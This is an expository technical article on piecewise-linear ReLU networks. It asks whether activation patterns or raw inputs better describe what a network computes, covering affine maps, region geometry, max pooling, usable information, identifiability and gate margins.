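# Activation patterns and raw inputs as descriptions of what a piecewise-linear neural network computes

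## Gates, activation patterns and the affine maps they select

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score for each thing the photograph might show. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero.

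A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. An input's region depends on which ReLUs are on, passing their number through, and which are off. The list of these on/off states is the input's activation pattern. We can therefore describe the situation a network is in by giving either the input or the pattern, and the question here is whether the pattern better describes what the network does.

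### From one gate to the whole network

Call the number a unit receives before its nonlinearity the pre-activation, z. Then

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) = g · z, where g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise.

The factor g is the unit's gate. Writing the unit this way separates the discrete choice of g from the multiplication. Once g is fixed, the unit only multiplies z by a constant. In *Deep ReLU Programming*, Hinz and van de Geer (2021) count a unit with z = 0 as off, note that this choice is arbitrary, and prove that the other choice would leave every pre-activation in the network unchanged.

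Now take a full layer with weight matrix W, bias vector b and incoming numbers h. Put the layer's gates on the diagonal of a square matrix D, with zeros everywhere else, and the layer's output is D(Wh + b). A network with two hidden layers and a final affine layer is then

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁) x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is the slope and the second the offset of the effective map, the affine function the network applies at x. Further layers only lengthen the products. Each bias passes through the gates of its own layer and every later one, so the offset, like the slope, changes with the pattern. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, append a 1 to every layer's vector, which folds the biases into the weight matrices and leaves a single product.

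Inside a region, the slope of the effective map equals the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, point out that standard automatic differentiation software therefore returns the slope directly, without anyone multiplying these matrices by hand, and that subtracting slope times input from the output gives the offset.

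All the nonlinearity is now in the D matrices, which depend on x and can be found only by running the network on x. Hinz and van de Geer therefore distinguish the real network from a frozen copy whose gates are fixed at the values they took for one particular input. The two agree at that input and at every other input with the same activation pattern. Elsewhere, the frozen copy still computes the same affine function, while the real network may switch to a different one.

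### A network with two gates

Here is a network small enough to do on paper, with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The first gate is on when x₁ > x₂, and the second is on when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The boundary lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges, one for each activation pattern.

| Pattern | Inputs that have it | Effective map |
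|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| 1, 0 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 0, 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −x₁ − x₂ + 1 |
| 0, 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

At the input (1, 0.5) both pre-activations are 0.5, so both gates are on. The map is 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, and the output is 0.5. At (3, 1) the pre-activations are 2 and 3. Both gates are on, so the map is the same, and the output is 1. At (0.7, 0.25) the pre-activations are 0.45 and −0.05. The second gate is off, so the map is 2x₁ − 2x₂, and the output is 0.9.

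The distance between two inputs does not determine whether they share an affine map. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (3, 1) are 2.06 apart and share a map, while (0.7, 0.25) is only 0.39 from (1, 0.5) and has a different one. The usual distance between activation patterns is the Hamming distance, the number of gates in which they differ. It is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so it ranks the pairs in the opposite order.

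How much the wrong map matters depends on whether one wants the network's output or its slope. At (0.7, 0.25), the wrong map, x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, gives 0.95 instead of 0.9. The error is small because this input lies very near a boundary, and the maps on either side of a boundary agree along it, since the network is continuous. But even very close to the boundary, the slope is (1, −3) on one side and (2, −2) on the other, so the output rises twice as fast with x₁ on one side as on the other.

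The two slopes differ by (−1, −1), which is what the second unit contributes when it is on. In a deeper network, flipping one gate while the others stay fixed changes the slope by a matrix of rank at most one. All of a network's affine maps come from a single set of weights, so they cannot be chosen independently. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) study this dependence algebraically in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*.

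### Why activation regions are convex

An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. In the example, each region is a wedge with straight sides, and regions in networks of any depth also have flat sides.

We can see why by fixing the gate states and asking which inputs produce them. The first layer's pre-activations are affine functions of x. A gate is on when its pre-activation is positive, and the inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line, in two dimensions). Once the first layer's gates are fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are also affine functions of x, so its gates add more half-spaces, and the same holds for each later layer. The inputs that satisfy every condition form the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman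 (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use this layer-by-layer induction to prove that the inequalities pick out exactly the inputs with the given pattern.

An "on" condition is a strict inequality and an "off" condition is not, so a region can lack part of its boundary, and some regions are only a line or a single point. Every region is still convex, so if two inputs have the same pattern, every point on the straight segment between them has it too. For example, no gate changes on the segment from (1, 0.5) to (3, 1). *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) calls a change of gate state along a path a transition.

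Boundaries bend in layers after the first. Hinz and van de Geer give an example with first-layer gates on x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ and a single second-layer unit with pre-activation ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1. Where both first-layer gates are on, the pre-activation is 2x₁ − 1, so the second-layer gate switches along the vertical line x₁ = 0.5. Where only the first of the first-layer gates is on, the second-layer gate switches along x₁ − x₂ = 1, and where only the other is on, along x₁ + x₂ = 1. The second-layer boundary is therefore one line with kinks at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), where it meets the first-layer boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries bent hyperplanes and prove that, for almost every choice of weights, each is flat inside any one region of the preceding layers.

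In the same example, only seven of the eight conceivable patterns can occur. When both first-layer gates are off, the second-layer pre-activation is −1, so that unit cannot be on. In larger networks, a much smaller share of the patterns occurs. Vincent and Schwager enumerated the regions of a randomly initialised network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each, and found 166 affine regions, although twenty gates allow 1,048,576 patterns.

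A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine map. It can contain several activation regions, since two patterns sometimes select the same map, and it need not be convex. Hanin and Rolnick complain that much of the literature conflates the two notions. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use in that literature, some based on activation patterns and others only on the function the network computes. A published region count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. In their example, a six-unit network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has seven activation regions, five if one ignores those with no area, four under a definition that requires convex pieces, and three under each of the remaining definitions.

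### Max pooling

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest number in a small group, its window. The state of its gate is the position of the largest entry, rather than on or off, and can be written as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that position. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) gives the row for a two-entry window as (1 0) when the first entry is at least as large as the second and (0 1) otherwise. Stacking the rows for all windows gives a selection matrix, which joins the D matrices in the product. The condition that one entry is larger than another is also a linear inequality, so the argument for convex regions still applies.

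Pool the two quantities from the earlier network, without the ReLUs:

p(x) = max(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The first entry is selected whenever x₂ ≤ 0.5. At (0.7, 0.25) the entries are 0.45 and −0.05, and the map is x₁ − x₂. At (3, 1) they are 2 and 3, and the map is x₁ + x₂ − 1. At (1, 0.5) they tie at 0.5, so either selection gives the right output, and the convention is to select the first. The input (1, 0.5) therefore shares its map with the nearby (0.7, 0.25) and not with the distant (3, 1), the opposite of what happened with the ReLUs. The inputs are the same in both cases, so which of them share a map depends on the network.

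Max-pooling gates constrain each other as ReLU gates do, at least when their windows overlap. Escobar, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *Enumeration of max-pooling responses with generalized permutohedra*, take a three-by-three grid, numbered 1 to 9 row by row, with four overlapping two-by-two windows. The maxima of these windows, clockwise from the top left, cannot be entries 2, 6, 8 and 4, because entry 2 would have to be larger than entry 4, 4 larger than 8, 8 larger than 6, and 6 larger than 2. When ReLUs feed a pooling unit, Szymanski and colleagues count every ReLU that the pooling unit does not select as inactive, whatever its output, because nothing later in the network depends on it.

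Most of the other standard parts of an image classifier have no gates. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that convolution, average pooling and the additive shortcuts of residual networks are linear. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) adds batch normalisation, provided training is over and the normalising constants no longer change. Smooth units such as the sigmoid also have no discrete gate, but the formulas above apply to them only after the curve is replaced with straight pieces.

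### Where the question comes from

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) already described most of this view in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, the paper that made the case for ReLUs in deep networks. They wrote that the only nonlinearity comes from the selection of paths through active units, and that the whole network can be seen as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters, a view they credit to Nair and Hinton. They also suggested, more as an argument for sparsity than as a measured result, that if a representation is both sparse (mostly zeros) and robust to small input changes, the set of non-zero units should stay roughly the same under those changes.

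*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximal number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width, which gave a reason to prefer deep networks to shallow ones. Raghu and colleagues then counted activation patterns instead of regions. They wrote the states of all the units as a string of zeros and ones and counted how many different strings appear as an input moves along a path.

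The other line of work concerned which inputs get which piece. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) treated ReLU and related networks as "models of models", in which each input activates its own subnetwork. They hypothesised that "similar submodels respond to similar patterns", where "patterns" means inputs. If this is right, the gates sort inputs in a way related to the task, and an observer could learn a good deal about how the network treats an image from a list of zeros and ones alone.

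An activation pattern is a function of the input, so it cannot contain any information about the input that the input itself lacks. The raw input, however, contains no information about the network. Two photographs can differ in every pixel and still go through the same affine map, but this cannot be determined from the pixels without the weights. Any advantage the pattern has must come from which details it discards and which inputs it groups together. Calling the pattern a "better" description could mean that it stays stable when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, or that inputs with similar patterns tend to get the same label. It could also mean that the pattern makes it easier to prove something about the network's behaviour or gives a more faithful explanation of a single prediction. A pattern might do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

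## What an activation pattern determines and what it leaves out

A simple argument for activation patterns goes as follows. The pattern selects the affine map the network applies, so it captures how the network treats an input, while the input is only a position in space. The pattern therefore carries more of the relevant information. Patterns also measure similarity better, because inputs with nearly the same pattern get nearly the same map. And since all of this concerns what the network computes, the pattern is a fact about the function and not just about one implementation of it.

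The opening step is correct. The claim about information is false as stated, and the claims about similarity and about the function hold only under certain conditions.

### From the pattern to the map

For given weights, the pattern fixes the effective map. Alexandr and Montúfar write each entry of the slope as a sum over paths through the network. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at one output. It is active if every unit on it is on. The slope's entry for a given input coordinate and output is found by multiplying the weights along each active path between them and adding the products. If the hidden layers have two, two and three units, twelve paths join a given input coordinate to a given output. When both units of the first layer, one of the second and one of the third are on, only two of these paths are active, so the entry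 is a sum of two products.

The activation pattern determines which products of weights add up to the slope, but calculating those products requires the weights themselves. Without them, the pattern gives little more than a limit on the slope's rank, which cannot exceed the number of units that are on in any one layer. If some layer has only three units on, input changes can affect the output in at most three independent directions.

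Inputs that share a map can also have different outputs. In the two-gate network above, f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both gates are on at (3, 1) and (3, 2), so the map at both inputs is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The outputs are 1 and −2. If the sign of the output decides between two classes, these inputs get different labels even though their patterns are identical.

Sometimes an activation pattern leaves out only information that doesn't affect the class a network predicts. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, study networks without biases. In these networks, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every output by the same number, and every activation region is a cone. If such a network classifies photographs, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every class score but doesn't change the pattern, so the predicted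 class stays the same. In a network with biases, the same change in brightness can alter either the pattern or the predicted class.

### The information argument

The pattern cannot hold information that the input lacks, and in Shannon's theory the data processing inequality makes this precise. For an input X, its pattern A(X) and a label Y,

I(A(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The two-gate network has only four patterns, so its pattern carries at most two bits about any label whatsoever.

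The inequality holds, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat the underlying principle, that deterministic processing cannot create information, as an apparent paradox. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of its games without human data. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so by the classical measures the trained system contains almost no information, yet it plays at a superhuman level. They resolve the paradox by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power, for whom computation can create information.

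An earlier measure, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), fits the present question more directly. Its motivating case is an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans and is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. The measure, V-information, restricts the observer to a family V of predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

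Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss (a standard penalty for misplaced confidence) that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Under other restrictions on V, it becomes R², the share of variance that a regression explains. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a feature computed from X often has more V-information about Y than X does. The data processing inequality still holds, because the feature adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

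The two-gate network is an example. Let V be the linear classifiers, and let the label be 1 when x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1. A linear classifier can compute this label from the gates by answering 1 when g₁ + g₂ > 1.5. It can't do so from the coordinates, because the inputs labelled 1 form a wedge, and no straight line separates a wedge from the rest of the plane. If the label is instead 1 when x₁ > 3, a linear classifier can compute it from the coordinates. The pattern doesn't determine this label, because (1, 0.5) and (4, 1) have different labels but the same pattern, with both gates on.

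So whether the pattern predicts better than the input depends on the label and on the allowed predictors. If V also includes predictors that first run the network on the input, the input predicts at least as well as the pattern, because those predictors can compute the pattern. Any advantage the pattern has comes from computation the network has already done.

### Three tests

Three tests make the remaining meanings of "better" precise.

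A description passes the identity test if all inputs that share it have the same effective map. Activation patterns pass by construction. Raw inputs pass trivially, because no two different inputs share a description. The result is more informative for activation patterns, since the region of inputs that share a pattern is typically infinite. Its usefulness still depends on the data. If no two photographs in a collection share a pattern, the test has no pairs to compare.

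The similarity test is whether closeness between patterns predicts closeness between maps better than closeness between inputs does. This needs a distance between maps, and a natural choice is the size of the difference between their slopes. One could then rank many pairs of inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns, by the distance between the inputs themselves and by the distance between their maps, and see which of the first two rankings is closer to the third. Passing the identity test settles only the case where the Hamming distance is zero.

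The prediction test compares how easy it is to predict some behaviour from each description, such as the class the network chooses, the true class, or whether the network is wrong. The test has to use the same family of predictors for both descriptions, fixed in advance.

Proving a property of the network throughout an activation region requires only the identity test. Classifying an image by finding the stored image with the most similar pattern relies on the similarity or prediction test, and neither follows from identity.

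### Different patterns, same map

The identity test works in one direction only. Equal patterns guarantee equal maps, but equal maps do not guarantee equal patterns. The shortest example is

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

For z = 3 this is 3 − 0, and for z = −3 it is 0 − 3. Both gates flip as z passes through zero, and the slope is 1 on either side. Engineers use the trick deliberately to carry a number unchanged through a ReLU layer. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024), in *CantorNet*, use it to compute the smaller of two numbers:

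min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Only the last unit makes a comparison, and the other two carry x₂. Excluding the line x₂ = 0, the network has four activation patterns but two maps.

| Inputs | Pattern | Effective map |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ | 1, 0, 1 | x₁ |
| x₂ < 0 and x₂ > x₁ | 0, 1, 1 | x₁ |
| x₂ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | x₂ |
| x₂ < 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0, 1, 0 | x₂ |

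Activation patterns and linear regions correspond one to one only if "linear region" is another name for "activation region". Lewandowski and colleagues state that the correspondence holds, but their own minimum network is a counterexample to any stronger reading of that claim.

If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its gate can flip without affecting the output.

Stargalla and colleagues give a condition that covers both cases in networks with one hidden layer and one output. Group the units whose gates switch along the same hyperplane. Within a group, each unit's pre-activation is a constant cᵢ times that of a reference unit. If aᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight, crossing the hyperplane changes the slope by

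(sum of aᵢcᵢ over units with cᵢ > 0) − (sum of aᵢcᵢ over units with cᵢ < 0)

times the slope of the reference pre-activation. The map stays the same exactly when this number is zero. For ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) it is 1 − (−1)(−1) = 0. For ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is the absolute value of z, it is 1 − (1)(−1) = 2, and the slope does jump by 2, from −1 to 1.

This gives a fast way to check whether a one-hidden-layer network has more than one linear region, that is, whether any gate change alters the map the network applies. For networks with two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Comparing two given patterns remains easy at any depth, because it only requires multiplying out both maps and checking whether they are equal.

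Depth also brings a new way for patterns to be redundant. Consider

F(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1).

At (0.2, 0.3), (0.2, −3), (−3, 0.3) and (−3, −3), the second-layer unit is off, so the output is zero at and around each point. The first layer has a different pattern at each point, so four activation regions share the zero map. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) call the assumption that this never happens the Linear Regions Assumption. Under this assumption, each activation region is a maximal connected set on which the network computes one linear function. They say that earlier work had made the assumption tacitly, and they mention a layer that is entirely off as a case where it fails.

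Exact cancellation and zero outgoing weights disappear after almost any small change to the weights, so training is unlikely to produce them by accident. The layer that is off, however, stays off after small changes. With a bias of −0.99 instead of −1, for example, the four regions still share a map. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions have different slopes, which allows exceptions of this kind. One has to measure how often trained networks repeat a map.

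### Hamming distance is not a distance between maps

In the minimum network, the number of gates that differ between two patterns does not indicate how much their maps differ. The patterns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) differ in two gates but select the same map. The patterns (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) differ in only one gate, yet the slope changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This mismatch does not depend on exact cancellation. In ReLU(z) − 0.99 ReLU(−z), two gates flip at zero and the slope changes by only 0.01.

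The opposite error, where one flip has a huge effect, is just as easy to produce. In a network with one hidden layer, flipping a gate changes the slope by adding or removing the product of that unit's outgoing and incoming weights. In the two-gate network, these products are 2 · (1, −1), with length 2.83, and −1 · (1, 1), with length 1.41. Multiplying the second unit's outgoing weight by 100 does not move the lines where the gates switch, so every input keeps its pattern and every Hamming distance stays the same, but flipping the second gate now changes the slope by about 141. Patterns do not depend on the weights that leave the last hidden layer, although they do depend on weights between hidden layers, which affect later gates.

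The Hamming distance between two patterns limits the number of independent directions in which their slopes can differ. Alexandr and Montúfar prove that in a one-hidden-layer network without biases, the difference between two slopes has rank at most the number of gates in which the patterns differ. The same bound holds for deeper networks, because flipping the gates one at a time changes the slope by at most rank one per flip. For example, if a network takes 784-pixel images and two of its patterns differ in three gates, then changing the image along any of at least 781 independent directions has the same effect under both linear maps.

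The bound supports the similarity test less than it may seem to, because it doesn't limit the size of the difference in the remaining three directions. If the network has ten outputs, no slope can have rank above ten, so the bound also adds nothing once ten gates differ. With a single output, it adds nothing once even one gate differs.

### Relations among the maps of different patterns

Mathematicians have recently worked out how closely the shared weights relate the maps to one another. The central object is the ReLU pattern variety, which Alexandr and Montúfar introduced in 2025. For a fixed list of activation patterns, each choice of weights gives one map per pattern. The variety is the set of all solutions to the polynomial equations that the entries of these maps satisfy for every choice of weights.

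In a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases, if only the first hidden unit is on, the slope is a two-by-two matrix in which each entry is one incoming weight times one outgoing weight. The entries therefore satisfy m₁₁m₂₂ = m₁₂m₂₁ for any choice of weights. For two patterns in a one-hidden-layer network, Alexandr and Montúfar found rank conditions on the two slopes, on their difference and on the matrices made by joining them. They conjectured that these conditions imply every other polynomial relation. For longer lists of patterns, they asked which finite set of rank conditions would be enough.

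Finkel and colleagues answered this in 2026 for a large class of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They start from what they call bending relations, under which flipping a given gate changes the slope by the same matrix regardless of which other gates are on. These relations also hold for the two-gate network, although it has a bias. Turning on the first gate while the second is on changes the slope from (−1, −1) to (1, −3), a change of (2, −2). Turning it on while the second is off changes the slope from (0, 0) to (2, −2), the same change, so any three of the four slopes determine the fourth.

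The theorem requires that single flips connect all the patterns on the list and that every gate flips somewhere among them. Under these conditions, three kinds of relation generate all the others: the bending relations, the condition that each flip contributes a matrix of rank at most one, and an equation that sets one pattern's slope equal to the sum of its active units' contributions. The equation is necessary because the other two kinds of relation would still hold if every slope were the same non-zero matrix, whatever its rank. The patterns that a network actually uses meet both conditions whenever its units' incoming weight vectors are non-zero and no two are parallel.

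In one example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has six patterns. The six slopes have twelve entries in total, but only six are free. In general, the number of free dimensions is n₁(n₀ + n₂ − 1), for n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs. With 100 inputs, 100 hidden units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, and ten outputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns occur and each slope has 1,000 entries. The formula gives 10,900 free dimensions for all the slopes together.

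This suggests a way for patterns to pass the similarity test. In a one-hidden-layer network, each gate makes a fixed contribution to the slope, so adding up the contributions of the gates that differ between two patterns, with the appropriate signs, gives the exact difference between their slopes. Patterns compared this way pass the test perfectly, but the comparison uses the weights as well as the patterns.

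In deeper networks, a gate's effect on the slope depends on which other gates are on. In F above, turning on the gate for x₁ changes the slope by (1, 0) if the second-layer unit is on and has no effect if that unit is off. Alexandr and Montúfar extend their rank conditions to deep networks by counting paths instead of units, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. In one of their examples, turning off one first-layer unit closes six paths, so the path count allows a difference of rank six, although the actual rank is one.

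### One function, several networks

An activation pattern belongs to a particular network, and different networks can compute the same function. Rolnick and Körding describe two ways to change any ReLU network without changing its function. The first is to reorder the units within a layer. The second is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. Reordering the units only reorders the gates in the pattern. Rescaling leaves every gate unchanged, because a positive constant cannot change the sign of a pre-activation. Patterns are therefore more stable under rescaling than the units' numerical outputs, which it can make arbitrarily large or small.

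Other changes do alter the patterns. The minimum of two numbers is also

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where the network carries x₁ instead of x₂. Compare the inputs (2, 5) and (−2, 5). In the version that carries x₂, both inputs have the pattern (1, 0, 1). In the version that carries x₁, their patterns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Two networks of the same size compute exactly the same function, and the Hamming distance between the same two inputs is 0 in one and 2 in the other.

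CantorNet shows that networks can make identical decisions with quite different activation patterns. It is a family of hand-built networks that separate the inside of a jagged shape in the unit square from the outside. The edge of the shape comes from applying the function max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2) to its own output k times. One construction repeats a block of five units k times, so its size is proportional to k. The other builds the shape from straight-edged pieces with minimum and maximum operations, and its size grows like 2ᵏ. The patterns of the two constructions differ even in length. Lewandowski and colleagues call the constructions equivalent because their outputs are zero on the same set of points, but the outputs may differ elsewhere. The two minimum networks are therefore better evidence that one function can have several sets of patterns.

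Rolnick and Körding also prove a theorem that limits this objection. Suppose a fully connected ReLU network satisfies the Linear Regions Assumption, and the boundaries of every two connected units cross. Then, except for a set of networks with measure zero, the boundaries between linear regions determine the number of units in each layer and all the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling. They recover the weight between two connected units from how sharply the later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the earlier one's. Within this class, two networks that compute the same function have the same boundaries, and therefore the same patterns apart from the order of the gates. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum networks because two of their gates switch where the function has no kink, which violates the assumption.

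Rolnick and Körding turned the proof into an algorithm that relies only on a network's outputs. They recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of small two-layer networks, with very little error. Some networks were untrained, and others had learned to classify handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They sometimes could not recover a small fraction of the second-layer weights. This can happen when one unit is off whenever another is on, because a small change to the weight between them then has no effect on the output. The method also does not apply to networks with pooling layers.

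The positions of the boundaries identify the network here. A list of the patterns that occur would not be enough. Finkel and colleagues count the possible lists for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, treating lists as the same if they differ only in how the units are numbered. If no unit's weight vector is zero and no two are parallel, their formula gives only 34 lists for ten hidden units, whatever the number of outputs. Infinitely many functions share each list. They also prove that for almost every choice of weights, at any depth, a small enough change to the weights leaves the list unchanged.

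## How far an input can move before a gate changes

A small enough change to an input almost never changes its activation pattern. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost every input to a ReLU network has a ball around it on which the network computes a single affine map. The exceptions lie on region boundaries and have measure zero. But the theorem guarantees only that the ball's radius is positive. If it is smaller than one grey level of one pixel, two photographs that look the same will usually have different patterns.

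### The gate margin

The gate margin is the distance an input must move before a given gate changes state. To calculate it, hold all the other gates fixed. The unit's pre-activation is then affine in the input, so moving the input by δ changes it from z to z + g · δ, where g is its gradient. The gate switches when this number reaches zero. The shortest way to get there is to move straight along the gradient, or straight against it if the gate is on, and the distance is

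|z| / ‖g‖₂.

In the two-gate network, the pre-activations at (0.7, 0.25) are 0.45 and −0.05, and both gradients have length 1.41. The gate margins are therefore 0.32 and 0.035.

A small pre-activation does not by itself mean that a small change in the input will flip the gate. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 multiplies both z and g by 100, so the margin stays the same.

The formula above uses Euclidean distance (the L2 norm). Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, more often limits the change in each pixel to some amount ε. The most effective change then moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g. This shifts z by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, so the margin is |z| / ‖g‖₁. For the second gate at (0.7, 0.25) the margin is 0.05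 / 2 = 0.025, and adding 0.025 to both coordinates brings their sum to 1. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the general rule that when the p-norm measures the input change, the margin is |z| divided by the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For images, the margin depends heavily on the choice of norm. If a gradient is spread evenly over 784 pixels, its L1 norm is 28 times its L2 norm, so the per-pixel margin is 28 times smaller than the Euclidean one.

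### The distance to the edge of the region

The smallest of these values over all the gates is the exact distance from the input to the edge of its activation region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove this in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. The region is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each gate, and the formula gives the distance from the input to each half-space's boundary. A ball around the input fits inside the region exactly when it fits inside every half-space, so its largest possible radius is the distance to the nearest boundary.

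For gates other than the nearest one, the formula is only an estimate, because the boundaries of deeper gates bend where earlier gates switch. In the earlier example, the first-layer gates are on x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the second-layer pre-activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1. At (0.9, 0.8) both first-layer gates are on, the second-layer pre-activation is 2x₁ − 1 = 0.8, and the formula gives a margin of 0.4. The boundary's nearest point to the input is its corner at (0.5, 0.5), so the true distance is 0.5.

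The formula can also overestimate the margin. At (−1, 0) both first-layer gates are off and the second-layer gradient is zero, so the formula gives an infinite margin. But the second-layer gate switches at (0, 1), only 1.41 away, because the gate on x₁ + x₂ turns on along the way.

When an input leaves its region, the effective map may stay the same, since neighbouring patterns can share one, and so may the predicted class. Croce and colleagues compare the distance to the region's edge with the distance at which the current effective map would start to favour another class. If the region's edge is nearer, no change smaller than the distance to that edge can alter the class, though the smallest change that does may be much larger. If the class boundary is nearer, it lies inside the region, and the distance to it is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the class.

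### Max-pooling switches

For a max-pooling unit, the gate changes when another entry overtakes the winner. If the winner is entry i, with value zᵢ and gradient gᵢ, the margin is the smallest value of

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

over all its rivals j. In a two-entry window this is the gap between the entries divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. For p(x) = max(x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.7, 0.25), the gap is 0.5 and the gradients differ by (0, −2), so the margin is 0.25. That is the distance to the line x₂ = 0.5, where the selection changes.

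An entry with a lower value than the runner-up can overtake the winner after a smaller change in the input. Suppose the winner is 5 and the other entries are 4.9 and 4. If the gradient of the 4.9 entry differs from the winner's by a vector of length 0.1, and that of the 4 entry by a vector of length 10, the input must move a distance of 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the 4.9 entry to reach the winner, but only 1/10 = 0.1 for the 4 entry.

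Each max-pooling window of N entries adds N − 1 conditions to the description of the region. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend average pooling or convolutions with larger strides, which add none. However, raising every entry in a max-pooling window by the same amount cannot change which entry is largest, though it can easily switch a ReLU.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) analyses Gaussian noise on the entries of a window and defines a "switch event" as a lower entry overtaking the top one. For two entries with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of a switch works out to 24% when the gap between them is σ and 0.2% when it is 4σ. In a flat patch of an image, where four entries tie, noise makes each equally likely to become the largest, so three times out of four the largest entry differs from the one that the tie-breaking convention selects.

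These switches can be frequent without changing the output much. The pooled value never moves by more than the largest noise value in the window. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* uses this to bound the pooled value's mean squared error by σ²(2 log(2k) + 2) for a window of k entries, which is about 6σ² for four entries. When the gap is large compared with the noise, the error approaches σ², the error of a single entry.

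### Most gates, or all of them

The claim that all gates keep their state under a small perturbation is much stronger than the claim that most do, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a network has 10,000 gates and a perturbation flips each one independently with probability 0.001. Ten gates flip on average, leaving about 99.9% of the pattern unchanged. But the probability that no gate flips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. For a 99% chance of keeping the whole pattern, each gate's flip probability would have to be about one in a million.

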